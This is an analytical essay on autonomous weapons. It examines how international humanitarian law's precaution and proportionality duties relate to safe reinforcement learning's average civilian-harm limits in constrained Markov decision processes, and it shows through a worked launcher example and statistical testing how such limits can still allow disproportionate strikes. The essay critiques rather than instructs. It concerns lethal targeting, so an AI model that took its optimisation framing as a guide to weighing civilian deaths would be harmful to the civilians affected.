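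A bad outcome therefore does not prove a breach. Johansen (2018), in *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image*, writes that verification does not mean certainty and that the law may accept an error if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Her example is a compound that the attacker believed was only a military training camp, where it may not have been reasonable to expect civilians. Johansen, who was Norway's acting Judge Advocate General, doubts that the law accepts machines' errors as readily. A machine's mistakes may be systematic, and it seems odd to call them reasonable.

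If the lorry was alone on a track that had been empty for weeks, and recent photographs showed no traffic, the commander may well have acted reasonably, and the deaths would not change that. But suppose a morning report had described families leaving the town by that road. The report and the certificate would both be part of the information available, so a reasonable commander with that report would not expect 0.2 deaths just because the certificate gave that figure.

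The lorry also shows that the certified figure combines harms that Article 57 treats differently. The weapon mistook the family's lorry for a launcher, so the main issue is whether the commander did everything feasible to verify the target. The risk of such mistakes still belongs in the forecast of harm, and the ICRC's 1973 commentary urged attackers to consider their "probable or possible errors". But an average of 0.2 could consist entirely of people near real launchers, or entirely of people in vehicles that the weapon had misidentified. The commander would need to know which, because a smaller warhead might save people in a house near a launcher but would do little for a family in a lorry that the weapon is aiming at.

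Sari extends his argument about timing to proportionality. The expected harm and the military advantage both depend on what the target is, where it is and who is nearby. He concludes that the rule applies only once someone or something has selected a specific target, which for an autonomous weapon means after activation. The rule still binds the commander, and Sari sees three ways to comply. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person who judges proportionality, which slows the attack. The weapon can make that judgement itself, though he doubts that current systems can. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which requires less advanced technology but greatly reduces the weapon's military usefulness.

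Proportionality probably applies to some extent even before the weapon selects a target. Article 57 tells planners to refrain from "deciding to launch" a disproportionate attack, and in the launcher case the last human decision to launch anything is the decision to activate the weapon. The commander can already use the area, the hour and the reports about the road to make a rough estimate of civilian harm. If any likely strike there would do excessive harm, the commander should not send the weapon. But Sari shows that this estimate may be badly out of date by the time the weapon finds a launcher parked against a farmhouse.

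Armies have long taken shortcuts with targets like mobile launchers. Quéguiner accepts that when a target appears suddenly, attackers may have to analyze it faster, using criteria they set in advance. This gives some support to using a weapon policy, which is also a set of criteria fixed beforehand. But he insists that fast procedures must still allow practical precautions. He cites Iraq in 2003, where American estimates of civilian harm reportedly worked fairly well for planned targets but not for sudden ones, where the result was often disproportionate bombing.

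### Cancelling or suspending the attack

Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if, after planning, the target turns out to be civilian or specially protected, or the likely civilian harm turns out to be excessive. The provision does not name who must do this. The 1973 draft placed the duty on "those who launch an attack", and only "if possible", but the final text has neither phrase. The ICRC's reasons for a duty at this later stage were that earlier observations might be partly wrong and that circumstances might have changed profoundly since the planning. Both could easily happen during a three-hour search.

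The wording is impersonal, so the duty extends beyond planners. Quéguiner thinks it binds first the people carrying out the attack, who may see things that the planners could not. He gives the example of a tank driver who has orders to destroy a bridge and notices a crowd of fleeing civilians sheltering beneath it. The driver cannot assume that the planners allowed for the civilians, and must at least suspend the attack until they have left or someone has confirmed the order. In Quéguiner's view, instructions given in advance can never be definitive. Sari quotes the ICRC as saying that such instructions "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions". A weapon policy is like an advance instruction in this respect, and the certificate is evidence about how well the policy has worked elsewhere.

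Two incidents from NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999 show how late in an attack the duty can apply. On 14 April, after several strikes on a convoy they believed was military, planners began to doubt this because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. It reported civilian vehicles among the military ones, and NATO cancelled all further attacks. Quéguiner thinks the planners were right to stop but should have had their doubts before the first strikes. In the other incident, a pilot released a weapon at a radar, then noticed a church beside it and steered the weapon into the woods.

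In both incidents a person noticed something, but in the launcher case the crucial information may exist only as an image in the weapon's memory. The treaty does not specify to whom the problem must become apparent, so a commander could argue that nothing became apparent because nobody was watching. That argument would be poor if the commander chose not to use an available video link, because the duty of constant care lasts throughout the operation and Quéguiner denies that his tank driver may carry on in "wilful blindness". It would be stronger if enemy jamming had made any link impossible, although the commander should have considered that possibility before sending the weapon to a place where conditions could change.

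The duty also applies between strikes. Johansen notes that when an attack goes wrong, the damage assessment may lead to an expectation of corrections. If the weapon had two missiles left after hitting the lorry, and the commander learned of the mistake while still able to recall the weapon, the commander would have to suspend the search at least until someone found out why the weapon had misidentified the lorry as a launcher.

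## What an average harm limit guarantees

A commander who has to forecast the harm from one attack needs to know what a certified average of, say, 0.1 civilian deaths per mission rules out. That depends on how engineers define the limit and how it affects training. A calculation with only three kinds of scene shows most of the difficulty. It assumes that the certificate is exactly right, with no sampling error in the trials and the same mix of situations in the war as in the trials.

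### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process describes a task as a series of steps. At each step the system is in some state and the policy picks an action. Chance then determines the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. In the constrained version, every step has a reward and a cost, and the limit applies to the expected total cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as one of the most popular ways to express a safety requirement. In symbols, the task is to

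maximise R(π) = E[r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + …]

subject to C(π) = E[c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + …] ≤ d

where each sum runs to the end of the mission.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the launcher case |
|---|---|---|
| s | State: everything about the situation that affects what happens next | The weapon's position, the launcher, the people nearby |
| a | Action | Fly on, strike, hold fire |
| π | Policy: the probability of each action in each state | The weapon policy |
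| r(s, a) | Reward for taking action a in state s | 1 for destroying a launcher |
| c(s, a) | Cost of taking action a in state s | Civilian deaths |
| P | Probabilities of the next state, given s and a | How likely a crowd is to move while the weapon circles |
| ρ | Probabilities of the starting states | How often missions begin over each kind of terrain |
| E | Expectation, given ρ, P and π | The average over all the missions the policy might meet |
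| d | Limit on the expected total cost | The average harm limit |

Many versions of the model also discount later steps, so harm counts for less the later it occurs. A death in the third hour of a flight matters as much as one in the first, so a limit on deaths should not discount later ones.

The expectation averages over every source of chance: where the mission starts, how the surroundings change, and any randomness in the policy's actions. Wachi and colleagues first define the expected total cost of a mission that starts in one particular state, so empty grassland and a crowded road have separate figures. They then average those figures over all the starting states, weighting each by its probability. The limit applies only to this average.

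Engineers have good reasons to limit the total harm over a flight. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, find it more natural to define safety over a whole trajectory than for single states and actions, and point to uses in robot motion planning and finance. This suits a weapon that can fire several times, because a limit on each strike would let the harm from many tolerable strikes add up. Expected total harm also has the same mathematical form as expected total reward, so methods developed for one work for the other. But neither reason requires averaging across flights that start in different places. A designer could instead limit the expected total harm of each flight, given where it starts.

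*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts the standard constraint, which keeps the expected accumulated cost within a limit d, and states that this does not guarantee that the cost of every trajectory stays within d.

### Three scenes and one launcher

Suppose every mission finds exactly one launcher, the weapon identifies it correctly, and the only decision left is whether to strike. A strike always destroys the launcher and earns a reward of 1. Each mission then has at most one strike, so the dispute about what counts as one attack makes no difference. The weapon also never mistakes a lorry for a launcher, so the only harm left to consider is harm to people near a real launcher.

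| Scene | Share of missions | Expected deaths from a strike | Contribution to the average if the weapon always strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Village edge | 9% | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| Market | 1% | 5 | 0.05 |
| All missions | 100% | | 0.095 |

A policy that strikes every time causes 0.095 deaths per mission on average, so it meets a limit of 0.1. It also destroys a launcher on every mission, which no policy can improve on. The best policy under this limit therefore strikes in the market too, where each strike causes an expected five deaths. Market missions are one in 100 and account for more than half of the deaths.

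An average limit of 0.1 civilian deaths per mission caps the expected toll of a long campaign, at 100 deaths for 1,000 missions with this mix. It also restricts how common dangerous missions can be. Harm is never negative, so if more than 2 per cent of missions had an expected toll of five or more deaths, those missions alone would push the average above 0.1. But the limit sets no separate cap on any single mission. One mission in 1,000 could have an expected toll of 100 deaths if the other 999 were harmless.

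Researchers on safe reinforcement learning know this weakness well. A policy can meet its limit by balancing rare catastrophes against many safe runs, which Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) call "expectation myopia" in *SteinGate*. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, looked for this problem in policies from five standard algorithms for simulated navigation tasks with hazards. The limit on the average cost of an episode was 25. On one task, policies from the CPO algorithm averaged 19, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139.

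That result is only partial confirmation. The CPO policies also achieved very little, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for the best algorithms, and every other policy in the comparison exceeded the average limit. The study therefore shows that current training methods often miss an average limit at least as much as it shows what a policy can do while meeting one. The launcher case assumes that the certificate is correct, so the weapon does meet its average limit, and the market strikes still pass.

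### When harm has no price

When training handles the limit through a penalty on harm, it looks for a policy that does well on

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty for each expected death. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret it as a price. In the launcher case the unit of reward is a launcher, so λ is the number of launchers that one expected death costs the policy. If a strike in some scene is expected to kill k people, striking adds 1 − λk to the total. The best policy at a given price strikes wherever that figure is positive.

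With a limit of 0.1, the right penalty on harm is zero. Without a penalty, the policy always strikes and causes 0.095 deaths per mission, which is already within the limit. Mathematicians call such a limit slack. Harm then has no influence on the policy, so the market toll could rise from 5 to 5.4 without changing the optimal policy.

A slack limit matters even more for precautions than for proportionality. Suppose the weapon could circle for ten minutes until the market emptied and then destroy the launcher without killing anybody. Under a slack limit, civilian deaths carry no penalty in training, so striking at once and waiting earn the same reward and training does not favour waiting. Now add a 1 per cent chance that the launcher drives away in those ten minutes. Waiting earns 0.99 and striking at once earns 1, so the optimal policy is to strike at once, causing five expected deaths to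 avoid a 1 per cent risk of losing one launcher. The optimal policy under such a limit can therefore give no weight to the duty to choose methods that minimise civilian harm.

A designer could make the weapon wait by adding a small fixed penalty for every death, regardless of the limit. But the restraint would then come from the penalty rather than the limit, and a commander could not tell from the certificate, which shows only the average, whether the designer had included it.

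### What a tighter limit changes

If the ministry lowers the limit to 0.07, a policy that always strikes no longer passes. Training has to remove 0.025 expected deaths per mission while giving up as few launchers as possible. Each market strike kills five people on average, so sparing one life in markets means giving up a fifth of a launcher, compared with two launchers at village edges. The optimal policy therefore gives up only market strikes. Giving up all of them would save 0.05 deaths per mission, twice the required reduction, so the policy strikes in the market with probability one half.

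To meet a limit of 0.03, the policy has to exclude all strikes at markets and a third of those at village edges, because the village edges alone contribute 0.045.

| Limit | Strikes at village edges | Strikes in markets | Launchers destroyed per mission | Price of one expected death | Equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | All | All | 1 | 0 | None |
| 0.07 | All | One half | 0.995 | 0.2 launchers | One launcher for 5 deaths |
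| 0.03 | Two thirds | None | 0.96 | 2 launchers | One launcher for 0.5 deaths |

The fifth column gives the Lagrange multiplier. When it is 0.2, a market strike adds 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 0, so striking and holding fire are equally good there, while a village strike adds 0.9. When it is 2, a village strike adds nothing and a market strike subtracts 9. The multiplier is also the number of launchers given up per death avoided when the limit is tightened slightly. Lowering the limit from 0.07 to 0.06 avoids 0.01 deaths per mission and destroys 0.002 fewer launchers, which is 0.2 launchers per death.

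A penalty on harm can be found in this way for a broad class of these problems. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, showed that the linear programs involved have no duality gap. In the launcher case, this means that the best result under the limit equals the best result under the right penalty. At a limit of 0.07 and a penalty of 0.2, the penalised total is 0.995, made up of 0.9 from open country, 0.081 from village edges, nothing from markets and 0.014 for the permitted harm. The constrained policy destroys the same number of launchers per mission.

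The penalty weight alone does not determine what the weapon does. At a weight of 0.2, a policy that strikes in every market, in half of them or in none earns the same total after the penalty. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), shows in a small simulation that, as a result, the policy can swing between its extremes and never settle if training adjusts the weight more slowly than the policy. The post finds that nearly all the papers that adjust the two at different speeds adjust the weight more slowly. For the launcher weapon, the engineers might freeze a policy that strikes in every market or one that strikes in none, depending on when they stopped training. With a limit of 0.07, accurate tests would reject the first policy and pass the second.

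### Opposite treatment of identical markets

With an average harm limit of 0.07, the optimal policy requires a random draw. The weapon can therefore strike a launcher in one market but not a launcher in another with an equally large crowd, even though nothing it can sense distinguishes the two scenes.

Randomising is a general feature of such models. Kushwaha and colleagues trace it to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained decision processes and connect it with having several constraints, but the launcher case shows that one is enough. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves for a class of finite models that a problem with K constraints never needs random choices in more than K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* reaches a similar bound for some much larger models. The launcher weapon has one limit, and it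 randomises only in markets when that limit is 0.07 and only at village edges when it is 0.03.

Worse, the best odds of choosing an action in one situation depend on how often other situations occur. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* illustrates this with a system that starts on the left with probability β and otherwise on the right. From the left, it can stay there, which scores nothing, or move right, which earns one point of reward but loses one point on a second score. A system that starts on the right gains one point on both scores and has no decision to make. If the average of the second score must not fall below zero and β is more than a half, the best probability of staying on the left is (2β − 1)/β. That is one third when β is 0.6 and two thirds when it is 0.75.

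The launcher weapon behaves in the same way. If the limit stays at 0.07 and village edges stay at 9 per cent of missions, but markets make up 2 per cent instead of 1, the optimal policy strikes in a quarter of the market missions. If markets make up half a per cent, it strikes in all of them, even though the crowd in any given market is the same.

Engineers dislike random policies too. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. A buyer could insist on a deterministic policy, one that always does the same thing in the same state. Finding the best one is computationally hard in general, though the same paper gives an efficient way to get close, and it is easy in the launcher case. At a limit of 0.07, the best deterministic policy strikes at every village edge and in no market.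 It destroys 0.99 launchers per mission, compared with 0.995 for the best random policy, so sparing every market means destroying one fewer launcher every 200 missions. At a limit of 0.03, the difference is larger, 0.9 launchers per mission instead of 0.96, because the deterministic policy has to spare the village edges as well.

A more realistic model may also remove the need for randomness. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) relies on earlier results that deterministic policies are sufficient when states and actions vary continuously. Real crowds vary in size, so a policy could replace the coin flip with a cut-off. With a weight of 0.2 on each expected death, it would strike whenever expected deaths are below five. The policy would then mostly treat similar scenes alike, but the cut-off would still depend on the limit and the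 mix of missions.

The law lets commanders decline a lawful attack, so the random draw breaks no rule when it spares the second market. If five expected deaths are excessive for the launcher, though, striking the market is unlawful even when a fair coin decides it. Randomising also doesn't improve the balance between civilian deaths and military gain when the commander activates the weapon. If the commander knows that the launcher is in a market, the policy halves both the expected deaths, to 2.5, and the expected gain, to half a launcher. An investigator who asks why the weapon struck one market and spared the other will find no difference in the facts. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that engineers can make such random decisions reproducible with controlled random numbers, but that the problem of accountability remains.

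### Where the exchange rate comes from

Under a limit of 0.07 the weapon will accept up to five expected deaths per launcher, and under 0.03 up to 0.5. The limit and the frequency of each scene determine this rate, so it can change tenfold without anyone making a moral or military judgement about what a launcher is worth. The limit can also change without altering the rate. As the limit falls from 0.09 to 0.05, for example, the rate stays at five expected deaths per launcher, while the share of markets the weapon strikes falls from 90 to 10 per cent.

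The mix of scenes matters as much as the limit. Suppose engineers train three weapon policies to the same limit of 0.07, on missions that differ only in how often launchers appear near people.

| Open country | Village edge | Market | Price of one expected death | Strikes in markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0 | All |
| 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.2 launchers | One half |
| 80% | 18% | 2% | 2 launchers | None |

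All three weapons could be certified with the same figure, each correctly for its own test distribution. But a commander who sends one to a market should expect five deaths from the first weapon and none from the third. Whoever chooses the test distribution also chooses, perhaps unknowingly, how many civilians the weapon will put at risk to attack a launcher.

A ministry that decided one launcher is never worth more than one expected death could try to work backwards and set the limit at 0.045. With the original mix, the optimal policy then strikes at every village edge and in no market, as the ministry intended. But with the first mix in the table, the policy under the same limit strikes in nine markets out of ten. The ministry would do better to set the maximum expected deaths per launcher directly and let the average vary. Even then, that maximum would be the same for every launcher unless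 the designers assigned different rewards to a launcher about to fire on a town and one that has run out of rockets. A judgement of proportionality would treat those two launchers very differently.

The optimal policy applies the same rate in every scene, so no other policy could destroy as many launchers for the same expected number of deaths. Human crews are unlikely to be so consistent. But nobody judged that rate acceptable, so a strike can be efficient and still cause excessive harm.

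### Harm avoided in other missions

The market strikes pass because the other missions leave part of the limit unused. With a limit of 0.1, strikes at village edges account for 0.045 deaths per mission, which leaves 0.055 for the markets. Since only one mission in 100 finds a market, that is enough for 5.5 deaths each time, 55 times the figure on the certificate. In general,

allowance in a scene = (d − harm from all other scenes) ÷ probability of the scene

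where the harm from the other scenes is already weighted by how often they occur. Rarity makes the allowance larger. If only one mission in 1,000 found a market, the limit would leave room for 55 deaths there. An average limit is most permissive about exactly those situations that the army thinks least likely.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, derive the general form of this changing allowance and illustrate it with a lottery player who wants to keep the expected share of time spent broke below 0.3. If the player loses, as they almost certainly will, they can't buy a yacht, because that would raise the share to 0.4. But they may squander everything if they win, because winning is so unlikely that what they do afterwards hardly affects the average. Chong and colleagues take this as a clear sign that something is wrong with the form of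 the constraint.

Chong and colleagues were answering an earlier puzzle that runs in the opposite direction. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that a limit on expected frequencies can break Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the best policy from the start remains the best from every state it reaches. In Haviv's example, as Chong and colleagues retell it, a process may spend at most 12.5 per cent of its time in bad states on average. With probability one half, it enters a branch with no choices, where it spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a choice between rewards of $10 and $20 a step. The $20 option involves bad states 10 per cent of the time, which is within the limit on its own. But the average of 20 and 10 is 15, so the limit forbids the better option because of harm in a branch that the process did not enter.

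Both effects can occur with weapons. Harmless flights over grassland can offset a massacre in a market, and unavoidable harm on some missions can rule out a justified strike on others. The harmless flights need not take place. Expected harm is averaged over every situation the policy might meet, so if the army uses the weapon only once, over the market, the 90 per cent of situations in open country still lower the average.

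Chong and colleagues offer a partial defence of the policy in Haviv's example. It is still optimal for a modified limit, because the other branch has used up part of the original limit and left only 5 per cent. A ministry could defend its weapon in a similar way, by saying that it chose the best plan for the whole war and that such a plan may include steps that look bad when examined one at a time. This is a reasonable way to manage a budget, but Chong and colleagues admit that the defence is not entirely satisfactory, since one could argue that a constraint should not change with what happened earlier. They quote the mathematician A. Shapiro's requirement that decisions should not depend on scenarios "which we already know cannot happen in the future". They conclude that constraints should cover only the consequences of decisions that the decision-maker controls. A commander with a weapon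 over a market does not control flights elsewhere.

This difficulty is hard to avoid because the law requires people to reassess the expected harm. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, warn that a policy which satisfies a risk constraint today may violate it when the decision-maker re-evaluates the risk later. This can happen even if the measure of risk is consistent over time, as an expectation is. The launcher weapon's expected toll is 0.095 when it takes off but five when it finds the launcher in the market, and the duty to cancel or suspend the attack depends on the later figure.

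### Two different expectations

Proportionality also uses expected harm, which is probably why an average limit can look like a legal test in numerical form. The two expectations have different conditions:

average harm limit: E[harm] ≤ d

proportionality: E[harm given what is known of this attack] must not be excessive in relation to the advantage anticipated from it

The second line simplifies the law, which requires a reasonable judgement rather than a calculation, but it shows how the two are related. The average is the sum of the conditional figures, each multiplied by the probability of its scene: 0.9 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.095. Many other combinations also give 0.095, so nobody can work out the conditional figures from the average alone.

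The two expectations are equal only when the commander knows nothing that distinguishes this mission from the rest of the test distribution. The best forecast at activation is then 0.095 deaths. This is the strongest case for relying on the certificate, and it depends on the commander's ignorance. Suppose instead that local reports suggest that, in today's search area, half the launchers hide in open country, three in ten at village edges and two in ten beside markets. The expected toll of a policy that always strikes is then 0.15 + 1 = 1.15 deaths, about 12 times the average. Given the duty to take feasible precautions, a commander can't keep the lower forecast by declining to look for such information.

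A policy can pass the average limit and still carry out a disproportionate attack. The policy that always strikes passes a limit of 0.1, but its attack in the market is expected to kill five civilians to destroy one launcher. Whether that is excessive depends on the military advantage. Five deaths might be acceptable if the launcher was about to fire on a hospital, but would be very hard to justify if it had no rockets left. The certificate is the same in both cases because it contains no information about military advantage. Even a policy that never exceeded 0.1 expected deaths in any scene could carry out a disproportionate attack, for instance on a burnt-out launcher with a family living beside it.

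A weapon can also fail the limit even if every attack it makes is lawful. Suppose an army uses a second weapon only against enemy headquarters, and each strike has an expected toll of 0.5 civilian deaths. Destroying a headquarters can bring a large military advantage, so every one of these attacks may be lawful if the commander has also taken the feasible precautions. But the weapon's average is five times a limit of 0.1 deaths per mission. The army could get it certified by adding four missions over empty country to the test distribution for each headquarters strike. This would lower the average to 0.1 without reducing the danger to people living near the headquarters.

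## What testing can show about the limit

The three-scene example assumed the averages were known, but a testing body has to estimate them from trials. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that calculating an expected cost exactly would take infinitely many runs. The certificate may be wrong even about the average, either because the trials happened to produce unusually little harm or because conditions in the war differ from those in the trials.

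### Estimating the average

The testers fly missions, real or simulated, in situations drawn at random from the test distribution. They add up the civilian deaths and divide by the number of missions. A second series of missions would give a different average, so they also calculate a margin of error.

The policy that always strikes has a true average of 0.095 deaths per mission. If a strike at a village edge kills one person half of the time, and a strike in a market kills ten people half of the time, deaths per mission have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.73. The average of n missions has a standard deviation of 0.73/√n, or 0.023 for 1,000 missions. About 95% of 1,000-mission series would therefore produce an average between 0.05 and 0.14.

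A careful certifier would compare the limit with an upper confidence bound rather than with the measured average. At 95 per cent confidence, this bound is roughly the measured average plus 1.645 times its standard error. If the measured average over 1,000 missions were 0.095, the upper bound would be 0.133, so a weapon that actually meets a limit of 0.1 would fail the test. The testers would need about 58,000 missions with the same measured average to bring the bound down to 0.1.

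The 95 per cent means that if the testers repeated the whole series many times, about 95 per cent of their bounds would lie at or above the true average. It doesn't mean that 95 per cent of missions stay within the limit. The method also offers little protection against repeated attempts, because a manufacturer that submits 20 policies, each just over the limit, can expect about one to pass by luck.

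Testers can estimate average harm with far fewer missions if they choose where to fly them. If they know that strikes in open country kill no civilians, they can fly 500 missions at village edges and 500 in markets, then weight the results by how often each scene occurs. In this example, those 1,000 missions give about the same margin of error as 58,000 random ones. But the testers must know which scenes are dangerous and how common they are.

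Simulation makes it practical to run even 58,000 missions, but this reduces only the error from having too few trials. If simulated crowds scatter faster than real ones, simulating more missions will make the estimate more precise without correcting for that difference.

### Rare large harms

Suppose the weapon has a fault nobody knows about. Once in 1,000 missions, on average, it mistakes something in a crowded bus station for a launcher and kills 50 people. The fault adds 50/1,000 = 0.05 deaths per mission, which raises the average for the policy that always strikes from 0.095 to about 0.145, well over the limit of 0.1.

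The fault has a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring in any one mission, so it would be absent from about 37 per cent of test series of 1,000 independent missions (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). The margins of error for those series would also be too small, because testers calculate them from the spread in the deaths they observed. With the fault included, the true spread is about 2.4 times as large.

If an event has probability p on each mission, the chance of seeing none in n missions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it means that if an event never occurs in n test missions, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is about 3/n.

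The rule bounds how often harm occurs but not how bad it is. Testers also need a maximum death toll per mission to bound the average number of deaths. The table assumes that no mission can kill more than 50 people and that nobody died in any trial.

| Trials without a death | Upper bound on the rate of fatal missions | Upper bound on average deaths per mission | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 fault |
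|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1.5 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.15 | 37% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 0.1 | 22% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.015 | Below 0.01% |

Even 1,000 missions without civilian harm are therefore too few to establish an average limit of 0.1 at this confidence. If a mission could kill up to 200 people, the testers would need 6,000 harmless trials. If there were no maximum, no number of trials would be enough, because an accident too rare to appear in them could still kill enough people to raise the average above the limit.

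Extreme value theory offers a partial remedy by using the largest harms in a sample to estimate how likely even larger ones are. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to training and find that its curve fits the high end of simulated costs better than a normal distribution does. They also acknowledge that extreme samples are so scarce that individual values can strongly influence the fit. The method would help little with the bus station, because deaths among people standing near real launchers provide no evidence of a fault in recognising launchers.

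### When the war differs from the trials

Suppose now that the testers got the average exactly right, and the army sends the weapon to a town where 30 per cent of launchers are on open ground, 50 per cent at village edges and 20 per cent in markets. The same policy now causes an average of

0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.25 deaths per mission,

which is more than twelve times the limit of 0.1. Forty missions over the town would kill about 50 people, compared with about four under the original mix.

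Neither the weapon nor the danger in each scene has changed. If the testers had published separate results for each scene, anyone who knew the mix of scenes in the town could have calculated the new average. Changes within the scenes are harder to correct for. Families may start sleeping beside the road, or hot weather may change how a parked lorry appears in the infrared image. The old figure for village edges would then be wrong too, and reweighting the scenes wouldn't fix it.

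War also brings problems that are less common in peacetime. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals, unforeseen interactions with other weapons (including the enemy's) and measures designed to deceive or obstruct the weapon. It concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

An enemy can also change the mix of missions deliberately. The policy trained to a limit of 0.07 strikes only half of the launchers it finds in markets. Enemy crews may notice that launchers survive more often there and respond by parking in markets, although the Protocol forbids them to use civilians as a shield. If this raises the share of market missions from 1 to 10 per cent, and the share in open country falls by the same amount, average deaths rise from 0.07 to 0.295, well above the limit.

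Deception creates a similar problem for the rule of three. Suppose the weapon mistakes a lorry for a launcher only when the lorry carries long pipes and stands at a certain angle to the sun, a combination that occurred once in 10,000 trials. The error is rare only as long as nobody arranges those conditions on purpose. The confidence bound holds only if wartime missions come from the same distribution as the trials, and they don't when an enemy chooses the scenes. It is well worth having a team play the enemy and look for such weaknesses, but the team will find only the tricks it thinks of.

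### From the average to the single case

Even with plenty of trials, unchanged conditions and no clever enemy, testers would have trouble getting a reliable figure from their results for every situation the weapon might meet. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) study a closely related problem in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. A statistician has data on the features and outcomes of past cases and wants to predict a range for the outcome of a new case. In their example, a doctor tells a patient how far a drug is likely to lower their blood pressure.

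Existing methods can produce ranges that are right 95 per cent of the time on average over all patients, whatever the distribution of the data. But those ranges might be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right more than 95 per cent of the time for older patients. A young patient would instead want a range with a 95 per cent chance of being right for someone with exactly their age, symptoms and family history.

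Earlier researchers proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, a method with that guarantee would have to give ranges of infinite expected length at almost every point where the features vary continuously. The data almost never contain an exact match for the new patient, and without further assumptions the outcome could change abruptly at exactly that patient's features.

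The paper's main theorem concerns a weaker guarantee, that the ranges are right 95 per cent of the time within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. This is nearly as unhelpful, because a method that meets it can do essentially no better than the crude solution of giving everyone a 99.5 per cent range, which is usually much wider than a 95 per cent range.

These results depend on four assumptions: past and new cases are independent draws from the same distribution, the sample is finite, the statistician assumes nothing about the distribution's shape, and no exact combination of features has a positive probability of recurring. The last assumption fails in the three-scene model, where all markets are alike and testers can repeat the market trial as often as they want, so the theorem does not apply there. Real scenes are closer to the theorem's conditions because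 they differ continuously in light, distance and the position of every bystander.

The theorem also concerns ranges for outcomes, whereas the commander needs expected deaths given what is known about the scene. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for that kind of average. Useful predictions about single cases are still possible if harm changes smoothly from one scene to the next, because results from similar scenes then become informative as the data grow. Barber and colleagues also show that a method's guarantee can hold within groups that the statistician defines in advance, provided that the system of groups is not too complex for the amount of data.

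For the launcher weapon, testers could define groups such as "market, daylight, more than 50 people within 100 metres", but testing each group separately would take many more trials. A random series of 1,000 missions includes only about ten in markets, and ten market trials without a death would leave an upper bound of 26 per cent on the rate of fatal missions there. Twenty kinds of terrain, five levels of light and ten sizes of crowd make 1,000 groups, and bounding the rate at 0.3 per cent in each would take about a million trials without a death.

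Testing alone cannot turn a guarantee about average harm into one for every scene, and a human expert with only the trial data could not do so either. That requires an assumption about which scenes are alike, based on knowledge of the sensors, the weapon and the place, and the assumption may be wrong.

### Single episodes in experiments

Experiments with simulated robots give some idea of how often single episodes exceed a limit on the average. Tetteh and Fleming trained one policy to steer a robot to a series of goals while avoiding a single hazard. An episode lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the limit on its average cost was again 25. The policy was good at reaching the goals, but ten of its 100 test episodes exceeded the limit, and those ten averaged 40.9. The policy almost certainly still met its average limit, because the overall average could have exceeded 25 only if the other 90 episodes,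 all within the limit, had averaged more than 23. However, this was a single training run, and results varied a lot with the number of hazards.

On a harder task, in which the robot had to push an object, policies from one algorithm had an average cost of 20, within the same limit of 25. The worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. A tenth of 204 is 20.4, which rounds to the overall average, so those episodes account for practically all of the cost. These policies earned almost no reward, so they are weaker evidence about policies an army would want to use.

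The same study had more encouraging results on a task with a simulated walking robot and a speed limit. A policy from that algorithm stayed within the cost limit in 199 of 200 episodes, and the average cost across five training runs was 2.4. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the worst episodes are easier to control when a policy can often be both safe and successful. Episodes that were both were common in the walking and running tasks but rare among scattered hazards. By analogy, an average limit may be a better guide to single missions over open country than along a crowded road, but that is a guess from robot simulations.

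In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) measured single episodes under changed conditions. In two of their tasks, simulated robots had to run under hidden speed limits that did not occur in training. The researchers compared a standard method with one that adjusts a penalty on cost after every episode.

| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Average excess when over |
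|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Standard | 12.3% | About 20 |
| HalfCheetah | Adjusted penalty | 15.8% | About 13 |
| Ant | Standard | 35.6% | About 6 |
| Ant | Adjusted penalty | 18.4% | About 12 |

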